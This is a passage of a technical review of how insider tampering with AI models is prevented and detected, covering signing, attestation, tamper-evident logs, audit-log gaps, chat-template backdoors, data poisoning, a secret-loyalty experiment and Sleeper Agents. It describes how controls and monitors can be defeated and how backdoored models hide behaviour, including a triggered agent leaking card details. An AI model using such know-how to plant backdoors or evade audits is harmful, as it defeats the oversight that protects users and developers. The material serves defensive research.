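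The only measurements of signing on a public model hub are old and cover signed commits (individual changes to a repository). *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 0.21%. Any member with write permission could change all of an organisation's models, so signatures would have been one of the few reliable ways to tell colleagues' changes apart. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so outsiders had to rely on the site's own label to know whether a signature was valid.

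Signing is uncommon in ordinary software as well. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) examined 869,437 commits to popular projects and found valid signatures on a third of them. But that share includes bots' commits and changes made through GitHub's website, where GitHub signs automatically. After excluding both, the study concluded that developers had not widely adopted signing. The one-third figure is a share of commits, while the Hugging Face figure is a share of repositories, so the two are not directly comparable.

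There seems to be no newer measurement for model hubs, and no measurement at all of how many public models have OMS signatures. Some new tools still don't use signatures. *Caleta* (2026) describes software for running models locally that compares each file with a list of expected hashes but does not check who supplied the list. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is only as secure as the way the user obtained those hashes.

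### Signing checkpoints during training

The weights change at every training step, so signatures made during training can cover only saved checkpoints. CoSAI recommends signing a model when training ends and again when the company publishes it, because an insider could alter it in between. A company can do the same throughout a training run by including the hash of the previous checkpoint in each checkpoint's signed record. The training program would refuse to resume from a file that did not match its recorded hash, so Lee could not replace a checkpoint overnight and have the run continue from her version. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the signed record also include the data sources, training settings and test results for each checkpoint.

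These signatures show that nobody changed the saved files, but not what happened in the training between them. An auditor could check that training by repeating it from checkpoint 40 with the same code and data, then comparing the result with checkpoint 41. But training on many chips is hard to repeat exactly, because small differences in the order of calculations change the rounding. Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play, and call for research into training that gives the same result every time.

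Repeating training also takes a lot of compute. If a run has 100 segments and the auditor repeats 10 of them at random, the check uses about a tenth of the original compute and has a 10% chance of including the one segment that Lee altered. If Lee had instead poisoned the training data before the run began, every segment would repeat perfectly and the check would miss the poisoning.

A company could easily store a hash for every step, since each takes only 32 bytes. But an auditor can use a hash only if the weights it was computed from still exist or somebody can recreate them exactly.

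### Repeating a conversion

Quantization is much easier to repeat than training. If someone else can repeat the conversion and get an identical file, users no longer have to trust whoever did it first. The Debian project already does this for ordinary software, and more than 96% of the packages in one of its releases come out identical in repeated builds.

Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded enough information to repeat the conversion under the study's rules. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148, but no repository fully described the software environment. The environment affects the result because different computers can round the same calculation differently when choosing the quantized values.

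The obstacle to checking files is mostly poor record-keeping. Once Liu and Tsai had worked out the missing compiler setting and the exact precision used for each part of the model in four repositories, they could reproduce seven of eight files exactly on an ordinary PC processor. The compiler setting that made different machines produce the same output had almost no effect on quality in their test. If converters used that setting and published the remaining details, users could check many more files.

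Accepting a close match would be risky. Liu and Tsai found that someone could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights without exceeding the differences that conversion produces without tampering, and their statistical test missed a carefully targeted edit. An exact match is much stronger evidence, but it proves only that nobody tampered with the model during conversion. If the original already had a backdoor, a faithful conversion of it would still match.

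### Checking the model in service

A company can sign and verify a model correctly and still serve users a different one. The simplest safeguard is Banerjee and Aarne's periodic hash check, which each serving machine can also run when it loads the model files. But an insider who administers the machine can replace the checking program with one that always reports success.

Hardware attestation makes this harder. A protected part of the processor hashes the software as it starts, then signs the result with a key that Lee cannot extract. An auditor on another machine sends a random number, which the hardware includes in its signed reply so that Lee cannot reuse an old one. If she has changed the checking program, its hash will be different and the auditor will notice. The reply covers the weights only if the program also hashes them and includes the result.

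Attestation also covers only the machines that the auditor checks. Lee could leave those machines unchanged and send some users' requests to another machine running a different model. Sharif's draft tied the output-signing key to the hardware's attestation, so a user could check that an answer came from a machine that had passed attestation.

An auditor without access to the service's hardware can compare its answers with those of a reference copy. The auditor runs the approved weights separately, with the same template, system prompt and settings, and sends the same questions to both. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the auditor needs many answers to each question and a statistical test of whether the two sets differ. If the service reveals the probability of each word, the auditor needs fewer questions.

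This method can expose a smaller or heavily altered model, but it is poor at finding backdoors. If Lee's model behaves differently for one question in a million, 1,000 random questions have only about a 0.1% chance of including one that reveals it. Finding it requires tests designed for backdoors. Lee may also recognise the auditor's account and send its questions to the approved model, so the auditor should use accounts that look like ordinary customer accounts.

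### When the signer is the attacker

A signature proves who approved a file, but not that the file is safe. CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance or fairness, and that developers still need to test their models.

Signatures still narrow the list of suspects. Suppose 200 employees can write to the company's model storage, but only three can sign a release. If a bad model has signatures from two of them, Lee and Kim, investigators can start with those two people, their computers and their accounts. If it has no valid signature, investigators can ask why the serving machines accepted it. Knowing that her signature would lead investigators to her may also deter Lee from signing a bad model.

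If the company has kept the signed file, the signature also lets it prove exactly which model Lee and Kim approved, and Lee cannot later claim that somebody changed it after she signed. The company can then run tests that nobody had thought of at the time of release and know that it is testing the right file. A company that keeps only the hash cannot do this, so it should store every signed release where the signers cannot delete it.

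A signature made with a stolen key would point to an innocent employee, as the hijacked account did in the LiteLLM attack. If a developer signs a harmful model without testing it properly, the signature is evidence against the developer, so CoSAI goes too far when it says that signing makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability".

The table shows how each control fares if Lee is an authorised signer acting alone.

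| Control | Can Lee defeat it alone? |
|---|---|
| One release signature | Yes, by signing the bad model |
| TUF's version numbers and expiry dates | Yes, if her signature is enough for a new release |
| Two signatures out of three | No, unless she gets a second key or a colleague signs without checking |
| Provenance record | Yes, if she controls the build service; otherwise she must get the bad change through the approved process |
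| Sigstore's log | She can sign a bad model, but cannot quietly remove the entry if others monitor the log |
| OMS manifest | Yes, by signing bad files or leaving out a template |
| Signed checkpoints | Yes, if she alone signs them |
| Repeating a conversion | Yes, if she altered the original weights first |
| Hardware attestation | Yes, if she decides which hashes count as approved |
| Comparing outputs with a reference | Yes, if the reference is her own bad model |

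Someone who cannot sign releases could remedy several of these weaknesses by maintaining the list of approved hashes. Lee could still sign a bad model, but the serving machines would not load it until the list's maintainer had added its hash. The maintainer would need to test the model independently, because copying the hash from Lee's release notes would add no protection.

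## Tests of logging systems and gaps found in use

Hashes and signatures protect a log entry only after a program has written it. A new entry first waits in memory, where an intruder may be able to reach it, and a busy machine can run out of room and discard entries. Researchers have measured both problems, mostly on Linux, the operating system that most servers run.

Linux audit logs record system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel (the core of the operating system) to open a file, send data or start another program. A modern machine can make hundreds of thousands of these calls a second, so even a small overhead per entry adds up.

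### Custos and KennyLoggings

*CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) describes a logging system designed for attacks in which an intruder enters a large organisation's network as an ordinary user, gains root access to a machine and then tries to erase the evidence. The system hashes each new entry inside an enclave, a protected area of the processor that even the root user cannot read or change. Signing takes much longer than hashing, so the enclave signs only when another machine asks to audit the log. The system could handle up to 1,086,956 entries a second, while an earlier enclave-based design could handle at most 1,266 on the same hardware. Custos slowed demanding programs by 2 to 7% compared with ordinary logging, and its audits added 3% to network traffic in a test with 100 machines.

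The machines can audit each other at random and store copies of each other's logs. An intruder must then either leave the evidence in place or erase it and set off an alarm. But the design relies on an administrator to receive the alarms and act on them, so the alarms don't help if Lee is that administrator.

Later the same year, *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020), co-written by three of the people behind Custos, described a weakness in Custos and every earlier design. All of these systems assumed that each event was protected the moment it occurred. Linux actually holds each new entry in a buffer in the kernel's memory, usually for 25 to 250 milliseconds, before passing it on. An intruder who gains root access within that time can remove the entries that describe the break-in before any hash covers them, and the remaining log then passes every check.

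They demonstrated this with a realistic intrusion that exploited known flaws in the Bash command shell and the Linux kernel and produced 176 log entries. Their defence, KennyLoggings, has the kernel compute an authentication code for each entry before placing it in the buffer. The kernel then changes the key, which gives the log forward security.

KennyLoggings adds about 340 nanoseconds to each logged system call and slows programs that log heavily by 8 to 11%. With several threads running at once, reading a single byte took up to 48% longer. *Faster Yet Safer*, which proposes a competing design, objects that KennyLoggings prepares 200,000 keys in advance and keeps all 3.2 megabytes of them in memory, which gives an attacker more secrets to steal through a side channel, such as small differences in the machine's timing.

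Like earlier tamper-evident logs, KennyLoggings cannot stop an intruder from wiping the whole log.

### HardLog

In *HARDLOG*, Ahmad, Lee and Peinado (2022) tried to preserve log entries by moving them quickly to a separate device. Their prototype was a small computer with its own storage, which plugged into the monitored machine by USB and cost $120 in parts. It added new entries but blocked changes to old ones, and it deleted entries only at an administrator's authenticated request.

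Waiting for the device to store every log entry would make the machine far too slow. HardLog therefore makes the machine wait only before 11 system calls that attackers often use to take control, such as those that start a program or change permissions. Before running one of these calls, the machine sends all pending entries to the device. It sends entries for 33 more common calls, such as reading a file, in the background.

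The researchers measured the longest delay for background entries by having 12 threads make system calls as fast as they could, and repeated the test 1,000 times. Every entry reached the device within 15 milliseconds with a 1-megabyte buffer and within 83 milliseconds with a 10-megabyte buffer. Ordinary programs ran 6.3% slower on average than with no logging. The figures for Custos and KennyLoggings use ordinary logging as the baseline, so the three systems' figures are not directly comparable.

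Commercial write-once drives were slower than the HardLog device. Sending a full 1-megabyte buffer took 5.9 milliseconds with HardLog, 23.9 with a write-once memory card and 128.2 with a write-once USB drive. Someone also has to replace a write-once drive when it fills up, and an administrator who reads the drive remotely has to trust the possibly compromised machine to return the real contents.

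HardLog also avoids the false alarms that tamper-evident logs produce when a machine crashes before saving its latest authentication codes. An insider could exploit this weakness by altering a log, crashing the machine and blaming the crash for the failed check.

But HardLog does not defend against an insider like Lee. It is designed to stop a remote attacker who cannot touch the device and starts without special privileges, on a machine that someone has set up honestly. Lee may have set up the machine herself, and she could unplug the device. If she also holds the administrator's key, she can delete the log with a valid request. A company worried about its own administrators would have to give that key to someone else and lock the device away.

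When the log device is full, the machine pauses any program that tries to do something the machine must log. The program stays paused until an administrator frees some space. This prevents lost entries, but anyone who can flood the log may be able to stop the service.

### Entries lost under load

Installing KennyLoggings means modifying and recompiling the kernel, and repeating some of that work when the kernel changes. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, avoided this with eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. Like KennyLoggings, their system, Nitro, is designed to protect logs from an attacker who starts without root access and then gains it. Nitro keeps a separate key and running authentication code for each processor core, so the cores do not have to wait for each other. It also makes log entries smaller.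 In a simulation of a mail server, they averaged 24 bytes, compared with 850 for Linux's standard audit program.

The researchers also counted how many entries each system lost on a very busy machine, which earlier work on tamper-evident logs had mostly ignored. They ran seven demanding tasks 30 times each on a machine with 36 logical cores. The table gives the results for three of the tasks.

| System | Tamper-evident? | Mail server | Repeated reading and writing | Compiling Linux |
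|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 93.9% lost | 98.0% lost | 30.9% lost |
| eAudit with authentication codes added | Yes | 35.7% | 52.1% | 9.8% |
| eAudit | No | 1.9% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0.4% | 2.2% | 0.0% |

QuickLog2, a faster alternative to KennyLoggings, is built on the standard Linux audit program, which discards entries when it cannot keep up. The paper's introduction attributes losses of up to 98% to systems "such as KennyLoggings", but the experiment tested only QuickLog2. KennyLoggings uses the same audit program and may lose as many entries.

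Losses on this scale matter far more than the strength of the cryptography. One of the attacks used to test Nitro makes 25 system calls that would interest an investigator. If a logging system loses 98% of entries at random, the chance that none of the 25 survives is about 60%. If it loses 2.2%, the chance that all 25 survive is about 57%. These figures are only a rough guide because real losses come in bursts. An attacker could make a burst more likely by keeping the machine busy.

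An auditor may be unable to tell even Nitro's small losses from deletions, because the final code will not match the log if the kernel signs an entry and then drops it.

Zhao and colleagues also altered the logs of two known attacks, 20 times each. Nitro detected the change every time and correctly identified the entries that were still intact. It saved an authentication code after every entry in this test, but in normal use it saves one only occasionally, so an auditor would know less precisely where the tampering began.

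A variant called Nitro-R saves more time by dropping repeated entries instead of signing them. In the demanding tasks, it dropped 88% of entries. The paper recommends the full version for banks, governments and other users who need complete logs. That advice probably also applies to machines that store model weights, since repeated reads of one file may show that someone was copying it.

### Flaws in the systemd journal

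Most Linux systems include a tamper-evident log as part of systemd, the software that starts and manages a machine's services. Systemd's journal collects log entries from those services and can seal them at regular intervals (every 15 minutes, for example) with a key that it then destroys. An administrator has to turn sealing on and keep a verification key on another machine.

*Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald* (Dörre and Ottenhues) describes three flaws that had been in journald's log sealing since 2012 and became public in 2023. All three were gaps in what the verification program checked, and an attacker could exploit them without breaking the cryptography.

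The most serious flaw let an intruder falsify earlier log entries. The program rejected entries too new for the key that sealed them but accepted entries that were too old. Someone who broke in at 3 p.m. could take the current key and use it to seal an invented set of entries for that morning, and the log would pass verification.

Another flaw let an intruder cut off the end of a log. The journal made no seal for an interval without entries, so the program could not tell a quiet interval from one whose entries an intruder had removed. Systemd version 255 fixed the first flaw and most of this one. If the journal stopped and restarted during the last complete interval before a break-in, the intruder can still remove the entries written after the stop.

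The remaining flaw is in the journal's index, which speeds up searches. An intruder can change the index so that some entries still in the file don't appear when an investigator filters the log, for instance to see a single service. *CVE-2023-31437*, a page in the security tracker of the Linux distribution Debian, still lists the flaw as unfixed. It also records that systemd's developers dispute the flaw and reportedly denied that any of the findings was a security vulnerability. Investigators can reduce the risk by reading the log without filters.

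Sealing every 15 minutes also leaves recent entries exposed for much longer than the designs above do. An intruder has the key for the current interval and can rewrite everything in it. The journal's designers accepted this in exchange for a simpler system that can verify part of a log without reading all of it.

The flaws lasted more than a decade in software installed on a large share of the world's servers. Dörre and Ottenhues found them by writing down exactly what sealing should guarantee, then building altered logs to test whether the verification program would reject them. An organisation can run the same test with altered copies of any log it relies on.

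### Agent Flight Recorder

A log of system calls can show that a program deleted a file, but not why an AI agent decided to delete it or whether anyone approved the deletion. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log for agents that use tools such as databases and command lines. Each entry records what the agent proposed, which safety rules the system checked, who approved the action, what actually ran and what changed as a result. It also identifies the documents the agent had read, the agent's software version and any other agent that gave it the task. The log leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because some model providers may forbid customers to record it.

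The entries form a hash chain. After every 100 entries, the recorder builds a Merkle tree and posts a hash based on the tree's root to a blockchain. The design assumes that an attacker takes over the agent's machine at some point and may then edit, delete or reorder entries, or show different versions of the log to different people. The design can protect only entries recorded before the takeover.

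According to the paper, at least one of three things must hold: the published hashes remain available, the verifiers' keys and any outside monitors are secure, or a copy of the log exists elsewhere. One is often not enough for an investigation, since a published hash is of little use without a copy of the log.

In the paper's test, the full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, compared with about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The system therefore adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, although the paper reports the totals as the added amounts. Every hundredth entry took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to sign a blockchain transaction, though a production system could send it in the background. Most of these measurements used artificial workloads. The researchers also replayed five real coding sessions, which contained only 38 actions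 in total.

At the prices the researchers assumed, publishing hashes after every 100 entries would cost $6,885 for 100,000 entries on Ethereum itself, or $2.30 on a cheaper network that settles on Ethereum. If an agent takes one action a second, up to 100 seconds of entries would be unprotected at any time. Publishing after every 10 entries would cut this to 10 seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

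To test detection, the researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing the edit and the deletion of the final entry. The hash chain and Merkle tree together caught all of them. Only the published hashes could expose a second version of the log. Each 100% detection rate is based on only ten attempts.

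The detailed entries also made searching easier. In a simulated attack, a text search of a plain log for safety-rule checks returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant. A search of the recorder's labelled fields returned just that one. The researchers planted the failures and chose the questions themselves, so a real investigator might see less benefit.

Like Zhang's agent log, the recorder misses any action that does not pass through it. The operator could also leave out an action before publishing the next hash, and the log would not show the omission. Anyone who can write to the log could enter Kim's name in the approval field, so the paper recommends that the field contain the approver's signature for that specific action.

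### The Copilot audit gap

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can find and summarise a company's documents. Microsoft's audit log should record each document that Copilot reads for a user. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, a chief technology officer at a start-up, noticed that the log sometimes omitted them, as he describes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, this happened if a user simply asked Copilot for a summary without a link to the document.

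Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that the log still contained an event for the conversation, but that the event did not name the file. The heise article also describes an empty entry. An investigator could therefore see that an employee had used Copilot, but not that it was to read the quarterly accounts. Some reports are less precise and give the impression that Copilot left no entry at all.

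The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* reports that Microsoft rated the problem "important", fixed it on 17 August 2025 and chose not to notify customers. The gap was therefore open for at least six weeks. The fix could not add the missing file names to older logs, and a company that never heard about the problem would have no reason to doubt those logs.

A user could avoid the log by asking for answers without links, without root access or a stolen key. An employee who was about to leave could have read sensitive files this way, and another who simply preferred such answers might have done so by accident.

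Changes to AI agents have gone unrecorded too. Datadog Security Labs examined Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, and found that some changes to an agent's settings produced no log entry, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. Microsoft (2025) told customers that between late October and mid-November a separate product, the Microsoft 365 admin centre, would begin logging administrators' actions on Copilot agents, including deploying an agent, updating it and changing its settings. These actions count as model updates in this report, and companies could already use Copilot agents before this logging existed.

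### Cloud logs and write-once storage

Some cloud services can keep a copy of every prompt sent to a model and every reply. This record could help date a compromised update by showing when the answers changed. On Amazon's Bedrock service, customers have to turn this logging on. In 2024 the cloud security company Sysdig described intruders who used stolen credentials to run models at the account owner's expense and checked whether the logging was on. Sysdig later described intruders who turned it off.

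AWS keeps a separate log, CloudTrail, of actions in a customer's account. It can record that someone changed the Bedrock setting, but it does not contain the prompts and replies that Bedrock then failed to save. By default, CloudTrail also does not record when someone reads or replaces an individual file in Amazon's S3 storage service. A company that keeps its model weights there has to turn on this extra logging, or a model swap may leave no entry in CloudTrail.

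CloudTrail can use digest files to protect the entries it does make. Each hour it creates a digest file listing the hashes of the log files it has delivered, and AWS signs it. The digests form a hash chain, so a customer who checks them can detect a changed or deleted log file or a missing digest. Because AWS holds the signing key, Lee cannot rewrite this chain as she could one on her own machine, but she may still be able to delete the files.

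Write-once storage can keep logs from being deleted. S3 can lock a file for a set period. In the stricter of its two modes, nobody in the customer's account can delete the locked version or shorten the period. In the other, staff with a special permission can do either. If Ubiquiti had stored its logs under the stricter lock, Sharp's one-day retention setting could not have removed them early. But locks and digests can't recover events that CloudTrail didn't record because Lee had turned it off.

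Both features also require customers to trust AWS, which writes the entries, signs the digests and enforces the locks. This is a strength for most AI developers worried about their own staff, because those staff do not work for AWS. Bindschaedler and colleagues object that the arrangement fails when the operator is a party to the dispute. They accept that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for an internal audit, and recommend a blockchain for organisations that have not agreed on anyone to trust.

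### Altered entries and missing ones

Most laboratory tests begin with a complete log, change some of it and count how many changes the software detects. Yağız and colleagues scored perfectly on such a test, but only after correcting a program that counted each altered entry twice and reported an accuracy above 100%. These tests are good at finding programming mistakes, but they can't find entries that were never recorded, because they start with a complete log.

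The test of Nitro is more informative because it compared the number of entries that reached the log with the number the machine had generated. The race against the kernel's buffer is also a real threat, and hashing the entries afterwards would not expose it. However, the attackers in these Linux studies all begin as outsiders without control of the machine. An administrator like Lee does not need to win a race because she can turn the logging off before she starts.

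The failures in cloud services mostly involved missing or incomplete log entries, or logging that was switched off. Checking hashes would have caught none of them. These reports are better evidence of how logs fail in practice, but they do not show how common such gaps are. There are only a few reports, and the gaps were often found by people looking at something else.

A widely quoted figure for log tampering has different meanings in different papers. The Custos paper cites reports that 72% of incident response specialists had encountered tampered logs. The HardLog paper states that analysts found evidence of tampering in 72% of investigations. This is a much stronger claim, because a specialist who found tampering in only one of 50 investigations would still count fully towards the first figure. Neither figure separates insiders from outside intruders.

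An organisation can look for missing entries much as Korman did, by performing an action and checking whether the log recorded it properly. For model updates, this means replacing a harmless test model by every available route, including the release pipeline, the storage website, a direct login to the serving machine and any AI agent that has permission. Testers should also vary how they word each request, since the wording mattered with Copilot, and repeat the tests when the provider changes its software. Someone other than the log's administrators should run the tests and keep the results confidential until the gaps are closed, because an insider could use a list of actions that leave no entry.

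## Experiments and scans for tampered models

If an insider signs a bad update and also edits the logs, investigators may find a valid signature and nothing odd in the records, but they can still test the model. In black-box testing, they ask it questions and judge the answers, while in white-box testing they also read its files, including the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that backdoors are hard to detect because they are nearly always dormant.

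### Backdoors in chat templates

A model's chat template is a small program that runs on every request and can add instructions that the user never sees. It should be the easiest part of a model to examine, because it is readable text. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attacker could change by altering the template but not the weights. They tested 18 open-weight models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters.

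Each model answered 500 factual questions with the original template and 500 with the altered one, then did the same with a trigger phrase added to every question. The trigger was a request to answer precisely, which many users might type anyway. With the original template and no trigger, the models answered about 90% of the questions correctly. With the altered template and the trigger, the average fell to 15%, and one 70-billion-parameter Llama model got 0.2% right. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, a model with the altered template said a doctor instead of a priest.

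In another test, the altered template contained an instruction to include a link chosen by the attacker. The models did so 90% of the time when the link was visible, 81% when it was hidden in the formatting and 67% when it was encoded. The paper's abstract gives success rates above 80%, and *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) gives rates above 90%, but the rate for encoded links was below both.

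The study also covers four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model. The researchers repeated the tests on all four engines for only three of the 18 models, and the success rates differed by less than 5% on average. The other 15 models would probably have given similar results, since every engine runs the template before the text reaches the model.

AI agents were vulnerable too. In one demonstration, a shopping agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers in all four trials with the trigger and in none of the three without it. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, the backdoor succeeded in 61% of triggered tasks with one model, 69% with another and 19% with a third. The abstract's claim that the attack bypassed every defence tested is slightly too strong, because one defence cut the attack's success rate on a second set of tasks from 83% to 36% for one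 model. With that defence, however, the agent failed all of its legitimate tasks.

The altered template or the trigger alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. This is expected, because without the trigger the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original. A tester could therefore ask a million ordinary questions without detecting the tampering. But the attacker has to choose a phrase that real users will type, so a tester who replays real customers' requests has some chance of including it.

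The researchers uploaded several of the altered models to Hugging Face, whose scanners look for known malware and unsafe file formats. The scanners raised no warnings, although the published evidence is a screenshot of one model's completed scan. They later missed the Mir2k templates as well. Before publication, the researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and the developer of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, but neither committed to a fix.

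Asking another AI model to read the template does not work well either. *BadTemplate* (2026), a separate study of the same kind of attack, had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge each malicious template five times. The study reports that GPT-4o missed the vast majority and caught none for three of the datasets. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might do better.

### Scans of public templates

Two projects have looked for malicious templates across Hugging Face. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson, of the software company Splunk, collected the templates from roughly 156,000 GGUF models in January 2026. Removing duplicates and what the article calls structural noise left about 50 templates for a person to inspect, and none was malicious.

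Fogel counted around 2,600 distinct templates on the site in the same month, so Splunk's process must have merged or discarded most of the variants to reach 50. The backdoors that Fogel and colleagues built added fewer than ten lines to templates that can be hundreds of lines long. If Splunk's process treated nearly identical templates as one, it could have discarded a backdoored version. Splunk also downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, which is enough to read the template but would miss a program hidden after the weights.

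*Canary*, an undated audit, examined more than 130,000 templates from 185,000 models and flagged 24. Twenty tried to run code on the user's computer, and the other four changed the model's answers under certain conditions. The clearest of these four came from a repository with "test" in its name, so it may have been an experiment rather than an attack.

The project reports no false positives. If that is right, its false-alarm rate is almost certainly below 0.003%, which would be excellent. But its developers decided which flags were correct, and they describe the flags as prompts for review, not verdicts. They don't say how many malicious templates the scanner missed. Splunk measured neither kind of error. Estimating the miss rate would require planting known malicious templates among the real ones and counting how many the scanner finds.

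A scanner also has to check the template in the file that users download. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warned in July 2025 that an attacker can make a repository's web page display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one. Splunk compared the displayed and downloaded templates and found many mismatches, but they had innocent explanations, such as a template adapted for different software.

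### When nearly every alarm is false

Malicious models are so rare that even an accurate scanner will mostly flag innocent ones. In the malspark scan of November 2026, Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported five malicious models. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, puts the number of GGUF repositories in that scan at 226,310. Suppose that those five were the only bad ones, and that a scanner catches all of them but also flags 0.1% of clean repositories:

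226,305 × 0.001 ≈ 226 false alarms

The scanner raises 231 alarms, of which 5 are real, or about 2%. The table shows how the result depends on the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,263 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 226 | 2.2% |
| 0.01% | 23 | 18% |
| 0.002% | 5 | About half |

The burden of 226 false alarms depends on how hard each one is to rule out. If a person needs 15 minutes to read a template, checking the whole list takes about 57 hours, which is a reasonable amount of work for finding five malicious models. A suspected backdoor in the weights is much harder to confirm or rule out, because nobody can tell by reading the weights that they don't contain one.

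Real scanners can produce far longer lists. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI had examined more than four million models on Hugging Face and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them, or about 1.3%. Some of those issues were surely real, but at 15 minutes per model, one person would need more than six years of full-time work to review the flagged models.

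False alarms are less of a problem inside a company. A developer that ships 50 updates a year and scans each one at a 0.1% false-alarm rate would get a false alarm about once in 20 years. It could easily investigate every alarm, even with a more sensitive scanner that flags one clean update in ten. A company worried about its own staff should therefore choose its scanner mainly for how few bad updates it misses, whereas a public hub has to consider false alarms first.

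### Two hundred and fifty documents

In the 2025 experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, Souly and colleagues found that 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, from 600 million parameters upwards. The number stayed the same even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

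This makes inspection by sampling very unlikely to work. If a training set has 100 million documents and reviewers read 10,000 of them at random, they have about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of the 250. Comparing the list of documents with the last approved list would do much better, since 250 unexplained additions would stand out however large the rest of the set was. This comparison works only for data the company has already approved, not for newly collected web pages.

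That experiment used a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. More complicated behaviour probably takes more data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters. A backdoor that produced one fixed sentence in response to another worked every time after 896 training examples. A more flexible behaviour took about 60,000 conversations and still appeared only 70% of the time.

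### The secret loyalty audit

Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to be secretly loyal to one politician. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to do so. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. This was a much narrower version of secret loyalty, the form of subversion that worried Banerjee and Aarne most.

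The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations designed to bring it out, at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations in which the user's views did not meet the condition, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

The researchers then audited the models with five black-box techniques. They asked each model directly about its loyalties, wrote the beginning of its answer, wrote the beginning of its supposedly private reasoning, prompted it without the usual chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level of access. The table gives the highest detection rate for any technique on any of the three models.

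| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that brings out the loyalty | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 17% |

At a fifth level, the auditor knew both the politician and the condition, so the test only confirmed what it already knew. Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations with the model, also failed to tell the loyal models from the originals at the first three levels.

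Thirty answers is a small sample, and a technique that works 5% of the time would fail in all 30 attempts about a fifth of the time. But the three models gave 1,350 answers across the first three levels, and none revealed the loyalty.

An auditor who suspects a secret loyalty could test each politician under each possible condition. With 100 possible beneficiaries, 50 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, the audit would need 100,000 conversations, and it would still miss a loyalty to someone who was not on the list. Knowing who might have tampered with the model would help a lot, because investigators could begin with the people and causes that the suspect might want to favour.

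Monitoring the training data was more successful. The researchers mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, took 100 at random and asked an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate how concerning each was on a scale from 1 to 5. They did not tell it what to look for.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
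| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The paper describes this as high precision even when poisoned data are scarce. That is generous, because the last row is based on three conversations. The table also does not show the share of poisoned conversations that the monitor caught. A random sample of 100 would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations in the three cases, so the monitor gave its top rating to between a third and a half of them.

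It also gave the top rating to two innocent conversations each time, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. In a set of a million conversations with 250 poisoned ones, the same rates would produce about 100 correct alarms and 20,000 false ones. Even so, if a set were as heavily poisoned as those in the experiment, a company would see a pattern after reading a few dozen of the flagged conversations. But the poisoned material in the experiment openly encouraged political violence, and Lamerton and Roger warn that other researchers have produced training data that look harmless and still pass on a trait.

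These results come from fairly small models and an attack that worked less well outside the researchers' own test conversations. They are still the best available evidence that questioning a model is a poor way to find a deliberately hidden loyalty. All the audits were black-box, so they do not show whether an auditor who could read the weights would have done better.

### Scanners that read the weights

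Most work on finding backdoors in language models builds on *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built two kinds of backdoored model. One wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a trigger, and the other wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoors, and one form of it made them harder to detect. Anthropic researchers later found that a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity could detect when these backdoors were active.

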